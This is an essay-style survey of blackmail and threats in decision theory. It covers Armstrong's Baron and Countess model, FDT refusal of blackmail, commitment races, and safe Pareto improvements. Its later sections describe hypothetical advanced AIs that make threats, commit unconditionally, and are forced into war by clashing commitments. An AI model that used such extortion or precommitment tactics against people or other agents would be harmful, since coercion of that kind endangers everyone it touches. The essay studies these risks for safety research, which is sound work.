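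Next, the Countess acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron has no use for the right sandal, but he sets out to buy it before she can and sell it to her at an inflated price. Armstrong's definition applies to this purchase as much as to the letters, although most people would call it speculation. Nesov's comparison with a default also fails to distinguish the purchase from blackmail, because without the Baron she would have bought the sandal herself, and now she can only overpay or go without.

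The Baron then remembers that he already owns the shop and has told his staff to give its contents to charity, so he cancels the donation. This is a problem for the idea that the default is whatever happens if the other person does nothing. If the Baron does nothing, the sandal goes to charity, so he would count as interfering with the Countess just by keeping his own property. After a puppy chews up the sandal, he has the god Hephaestus make a new one, which leaves the god too busy for a while to take an order from her. A rule against making her worse off for profit would forbid him from having goods made for sale.

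The Baron reckons that the new sandal has cost him 19.98 pieces of silver. He publicly commits himself to accepting no less than 20, and orders the acolyte to kill his prize fighting kangaroo if he fails to get it. He would still profit at 19.99, so if the Countess offered that and he refused, both would lose. His minimum price is therefore a threat by Parfit's definition. If the Countess ignored every threat of this kind, she could not buy from any shopkeeper who refused to haggle.

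He has already paid his costs and has no use for a single sandal, so he would gain by selling it at any price. Covering those costs therefore doesn't make 20 a fair price. He considers giving her the sandal but decides not to, and Armstrong asks whether that decision is blackmail too. It would be under a folk norm that one of Nesov's commenters had described, which obliges anyone who can make you better off with no effort to do so. The commenter used the norm to explain why people resent railway companies that once put uncomfortable benches in third-class carriages to sell more second-class tickets.

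Defining "blackmail" more narrowly does not solve the problem either. LessWrong uses "blackmail" only for threats to reveal information, and "extortion" for any threat made to get something from someone. Under these definitions, neither the sandal nor Parfit's bomb is blackmail, but identifying extortion still requires knowing what a threat is.

Armstrong later described extortion as a threat that, if carried out, would leave the victim worse off than the default. He thought real cases are hard to classify mainly because people disagree about what the default is. When firefighters strike, for example, city hall and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public, and the payoffs alone don't show which of them is making the threat. People usually take the default from shared norms. Armstrong thought that choosing the right default matters less than having one both sides know,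 since they can then adjust to it.

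## Counter-commitments, updateless agents and commitment races

A Countess who can tell threats from offers still has to decide how to treat a Baron who takes no notice of her refusals. A responsive Baron threatens her only if he predicts that she will pay. An unconditional Baron threatens her whatever he predicts, and exposes her if she doesn't pay. She could refuse the responsive Baron and pay the unconditional one. Armstrong's post has no table comparing these policies, but his payoffs give the following results, with the Baron's first:

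| Countess's policy | Responsive Baron | Unconditional Baron |
|---|---|---|
| Always pays | (10, -10) | (10, -10) |
| Never pays | (0, 0) | (-100, -100) |
| Pays only an unconditional Baron | (0, 0) | (10, -10) |

A selective Countess, who pays only an unconditional Baron, never does worse than she would under the other two policies, whichever Baron she meets. But she gives the Baron a reason to become unconditional, since he then gets 10 from her instead of 0. If she never paid, he would lose 100 by becoming unconditional.

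Suppose the Baron must decide whether to become unconditional before he knows which Countess he will meet. If he becomes unconditional, he gains 10 from each selective Countess and loses 100 with each Countess who never pays, while those who always pay make no difference. He benefits if selective Countesses outnumber the refusers by more than ten to one. A refuser who becomes selective protects herself, but she also makes it slightly more attractive for Barons to become unconditional.

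The first comment on *The Blackmail Equation* proposed a way around this. The Countess would pay an unconditional Baron only if nobody, including himself, had deliberately made him that way. A Baron could then gain nothing from her by making himself unconditional. However, she would have to know his history as well as his code, and a Baron who did so anyway would still ruin her.

### Who commits first

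Another commenter answered that "who precommits first wins". Once the Baron has committed to exposing the Countess unless she pays, she gains nothing by committing to refuse. Her commitment helps only if he knows about it before he makes the threat. The commenter concluded that if the Baron does threaten her, she cannot have committed beforehand. That follows if the Baron's decision to threaten depends on her commitment, but not if he would threaten her regardless.

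The commenter who saw precommitment as part of a player's source code, not as an event, replied that there is no "first", and that the Countess's code might even make her ignore certain announcements of commitment. A third participant then restated the slogan so that it no longer depended on which commitment came first, saying that you win if the other player learns of your commitment while still free to respond to it.

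This version withstands the objection about source code and fits the table. If the Baron reads the Countess's policy before settling his own, she does best by never paying. If she reads his first, she does best by paying a Baron whose policy is unconditional. But when two programs exchange code at the same moment, neither has to settle its policy before reading the other's, so we can't use the slogan to predict who wins.

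A later commenter suggested that the Countess might commit herself to publishing the whole affair if the Baron blackmails her, and that he might then commit himself to blackmailing her no matter what. The commenter called this a "precommitment arms race", which would continue until one side gave in or both were miserable.

### What the newer decision theories recommend

UDT's advice to the Countess depends on why she thinks some Barons are unconditional. If they would be unconditional whatever she did, she should pay them and refuse only the others. But if they become unconditional because Countesses like her pay, she should refuse them too.

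In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to TDT and UDT. An agent following FDT chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome. They apply FDT to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish a secret and cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim pays $1,000. She predicts her victims perfectly, and starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

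A follower of CDT who receives the blackmail letter pays, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. A follower of FDT compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, her decision function returns "pay", so the blackmailer sends the letter and she loses $1,000. In the other, it returns "refuse", so the blackmailer doesn't send it. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

Refusing can be the better policy even if the blackmailer's predictions are sometimes wrong. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 that payers lose for certain. The break-even rate is 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that an FDT agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but this must be a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%. With Armstrong's payoffs, the Countess would refuse as long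 as a known refuser had less than a 10% chance of receiving a threat.

This blackmailer is a responsive Baron by definition. If she sent the letter to everyone, refusing would not prevent it, and the FDT agent would pay by the same calculation. So the example does not show that FDT agents refuse all blackmail. It also leaves open what they should do about a blackmailer who decided to send the letter to everyone because she expected them to reason this way.

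The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects even to the refusal. He had reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, you can escape ruin with a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain that you will never face a similar choice again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, because you have already been blackmailed and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table".

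He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. He also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who follow CDT do better, because they pay and escape ruin. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better because they receive fewer threats, but that depends on their surroundings, since someone might punish anyone who uses FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares would call that unfair, since they claim an advantage only where outcomes depend on what agents do and not on which theory they use.

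Schwarz would rather change what the agent cares about. A victim with enough pride would prefer being ruined alongside the blackmailer to paying, so he would refuse even under CDT. In Armstrong's table, the Countess would need to value defiance at more than 90. A responsive Baron would then leave her alone, and she wouldn't need a new decision theory. An unconditional Baron would still expose her, so her pride doesn't solve the problem of counter-commitment either.

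### When the blackmailer uses the same theory

If the Countess can bind herself by choosing a good policy, so can the Baron. A LessWrong post, *Do Timeless Decision Theorists reject all blackmail from other Timeless Decision Theorists?*, makes this point with an example in which A owns a cookie and values it at 1. B can send a letter threatening to destroy the universe unless A hands over the cookie. If B sends the letter and A keeps the cookie, both get −∞.

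The post treats A's commitment to refuse as a threat, because it forces B to choose between giving up the cookie and losing everything, just as B's letter forces a choice on A. The two decisions have the same structure with the players swapped, so a theory that recommended that A refuse all blackmail would also recommend that B send the letter regardless, and both would get −∞. The post concludes that TDT cannot recommend refusing all blackmail.

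One reply was that TDT gives no recommendation here. Under TDT, an agent should choose the algorithm with the best results, but A's results also depend on B's algorithm. You could work out B's best response to each algorithm A might use and then choose for A, but starting with B would give a different answer. Symmetry resolves this only when the players are in exactly the same position. According to the reply, TDT gives no answer even for a prisoner's dilemma with slightly unequal payoffs.

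Armstrong's payoffs are not quite symmetrical. If the Baron and the Countess both stand firm, each gets −100. He would have got 0 by backing down, and she would have got −10, so standing firm leaves him 100 worse off and her 90 worse off. So the reply seems right that symmetry can't decide their case. But it doesn't show that TDT agents refuse all blackmail, as its writer agreed.

Another LessWrong reader posed the problem as a story about hypnotism. A new mayor with dark secrets has himself hypnotised on a live broadcast so that he can never give in to blackmail. Soon every new mayor does this. On the evening of the next election, before the winner can reach the hypnotist, the local crime boss sends him a video of a hypnotist making the boss blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can no longer give in.

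Someone answered by writing the boss and the mayor as pairs of short programs. Most of the pairs reproduce results from the table of policies. For example, a boss who always threatens gets paid by a selective mayor, and both do badly if the mayor always refuses. In the remaining pair, the boss's program runs the mayor's to find out whether the mayor would pay if threatened, and the mayor's program runs the boss's to find out whether the boss would back down if refused, so neither ever finishes. Armstrong's programs avoid this because the Baron's program always supplies a tactic when it calls the Countess's.

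The person who wrote these pairs thought that advanced agents would stop simulating each other and choose something, perhaps a compromise, but did not know what. If only one agent could blackmail the other, the writer's best guess was that the blackmailer would make half the threats it could and the victim would always pay. Stopping early could be an advantage. If the boss's program stops after a second and returns "threaten", a mayor's program that is still running can only respond to that answer.

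### Commitment races

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes what happens when every agent sees this advantage. He considers agents who choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Such agents want to commit as soon as possible, measured by what each has learned about the others rather than by clock time. Each gains by committing before it has learned what the others will do.

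His basic example is Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, but if both do so at once, they crash. The Baron and the Countess are in a similar position if he can commit unconditionally to his threat and she can make herself unable to pay.

Kokotajlo also describes two AIs that rewrite themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for dividing the gains from an agreement, but they can give different answers. When the AIs meet years later, their commitments force them into a war because they disagree about what counts as a threat, even though each had only wanted to protect itself.

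One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and make better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early makes them commit before they have thought it through. He thinks becoming updateless does not remove the danger, because it amounts to making many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had not been able to bind himself to it.

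The later debate took up Armstrong's problem but made little direct use of his model. Kokotajlo does not mention Armstrong, although he notes that people had been thinking about the problem since 2009. Only three later posts and one comment link to *The Blackmail Equation*, and one of those posts is Armstrong's own sequel, while dozens of posts link to Kokotajlo's.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who "act like idiots" when they meet one that seems committed. He proposed refusing unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable, a policy that nobody could escape by committing earlier. Even an unconditional Baron would do better not to threaten a Countess who followed it.

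Kokotajlo largely agreed about agents who deserve to be called rational. He was less confident that the AIs people build will be like that, especially early on, when they may have absorbed the standard theories of rational choice. Wei Dai, who had devised UDT, doubted that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's handling of one game into a general decision theory. He thought it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race. Yudkowsky then agreed that there was a structural problem he did not know how to solve, and said he had been describing what a solution should look like.

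DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, explains why a fair policy might not be enough. It works if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side reads your policy and responds optimally. But you avoided basing your demand on theirs so that they couldn't exploit you, and they may have done the same, in which case two updateless agents are playing Chicken again.

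This weakens Yudkowsky's charge of foolishness. A Baron who believes that selective Countesses greatly outnumber refusers can reasonably expect to profit by becoming unconditional. If he then meets a refuser, they are both ruined, but the gamble may still have been good given what he knew. DiGiovanni expects intelligent agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but thinks the usual arguments overstate how certain this is.

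Martín Soto made a related argument in 2024. If you let your choice depend on what the other player does, you can avoid a crash, but the other player can exploit you. Ignoring what they do prevents this kind of exploitation but may lead to a crash. Even thinking about what the other player is likely to do gives you information that could change your choice. You can't avoid this tradeoff by learning everything and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what you had learned.

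Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it responds to whatever it learns in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said that the past self still had to decide which information should affect the agent's choices, and that agents with different beliefs would decide differently. He also did not think greater intelligence would necessarily help, since making a Go program more capable helps it beat humans but not copies of itself.

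### Recent proposals

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, argues that agents don't have to hurry. An artificial superintelligence (ASI) could think for as long as it liked, make its commitment, and only then simulate the other side. Neither side could gain by threatening the other, because each would have committed itself before it saw the threat.

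The two commitments might still conflict, so the post proposes penalties that make a small conflict cause only a small loss. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie and would leave the other side 49%. Each destroys whatever the other side takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point more for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each ends up with 47%. Without the extra penalty, a side could claim 70% at no risk, since it would still get 49% if the other side resisted.

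Four days later, the author reported a "potentially fatal flaw". A side could add an exception to its commitment, agreeing to give in to any opponent who had made itself immovable before learning of the exception. Adding it seems to have no downside, since it rewards only opponents who didn't know about it. But if agents add such exceptions, they benefit from becoming immovable before learning of each other's exceptions, and the race may start again. This exception is close to the one in the first comment on Armstrong's post and causes trouble for a similar reason. One commenter suggested refusing even these opponents, to punish their decision to become immovable, much as Armstrong's Archduke punishes the Baron for his choice of tactic. The author thought this might better explain why such races could end fairly, but was no longer sure that they do.

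*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, posted in May 2025, considers someone who threatens many victims. It quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should never do worse than a rock, which always makes the same move. Nobody has a reason to set off a bomb against a rock, because a rock cannot respond to the threat. An agent whose responses get it exploited would therefore do better to behave like a rock.

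The post replies that a blackmailer might have a good reason to bomb the occasional rock, which is to show his other victims that they can't protect themselves by becoming rocks. Yudkowsky's rule already has an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding, and this blackmailer seems to be one. But he acts for profit rather than out of spite, so his victims can't assume that such opponents will be rare.

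Another approach is to accept that commitments may conflict and try to reduce the harm when they do. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how a game is played that leave every player at least as well off, however they would otherwise have played. Suppose the Baron and the Countess agree to behave exactly as they would have done, except that exposure will now mean publishing only a few of the letters, so each of them loses 50 instead of 100. Both are better off if they would have ruined each other, and nothing changes if they would have reached a deal or left each other alone.

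It is hard to get them to behave as they would have otherwise. Once the Baron loses only 50 from exposure, he benefits from becoming unconditional if selective Countesses outnumber refusers by five to one, instead of the ten to one he needed before. DiGiovanni raises a similar worry about Yudkowsky's proposal that two sides with different ideas of fairness settle on a somewhat wasteful deal instead of fighting. A hostile AI might reject this procedure because it expects a friendly AI to demand more once conflict is less damaging. The friendly AI could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the hostile AI had refused to take part.

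DiGiovanni thinks safe Pareto improvements come closer than anything else he knows to a way for greater capability to solve bargaining problems, though he doesn't consider them certain to work. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AIs, published a research agenda on these improvements in April 2026.
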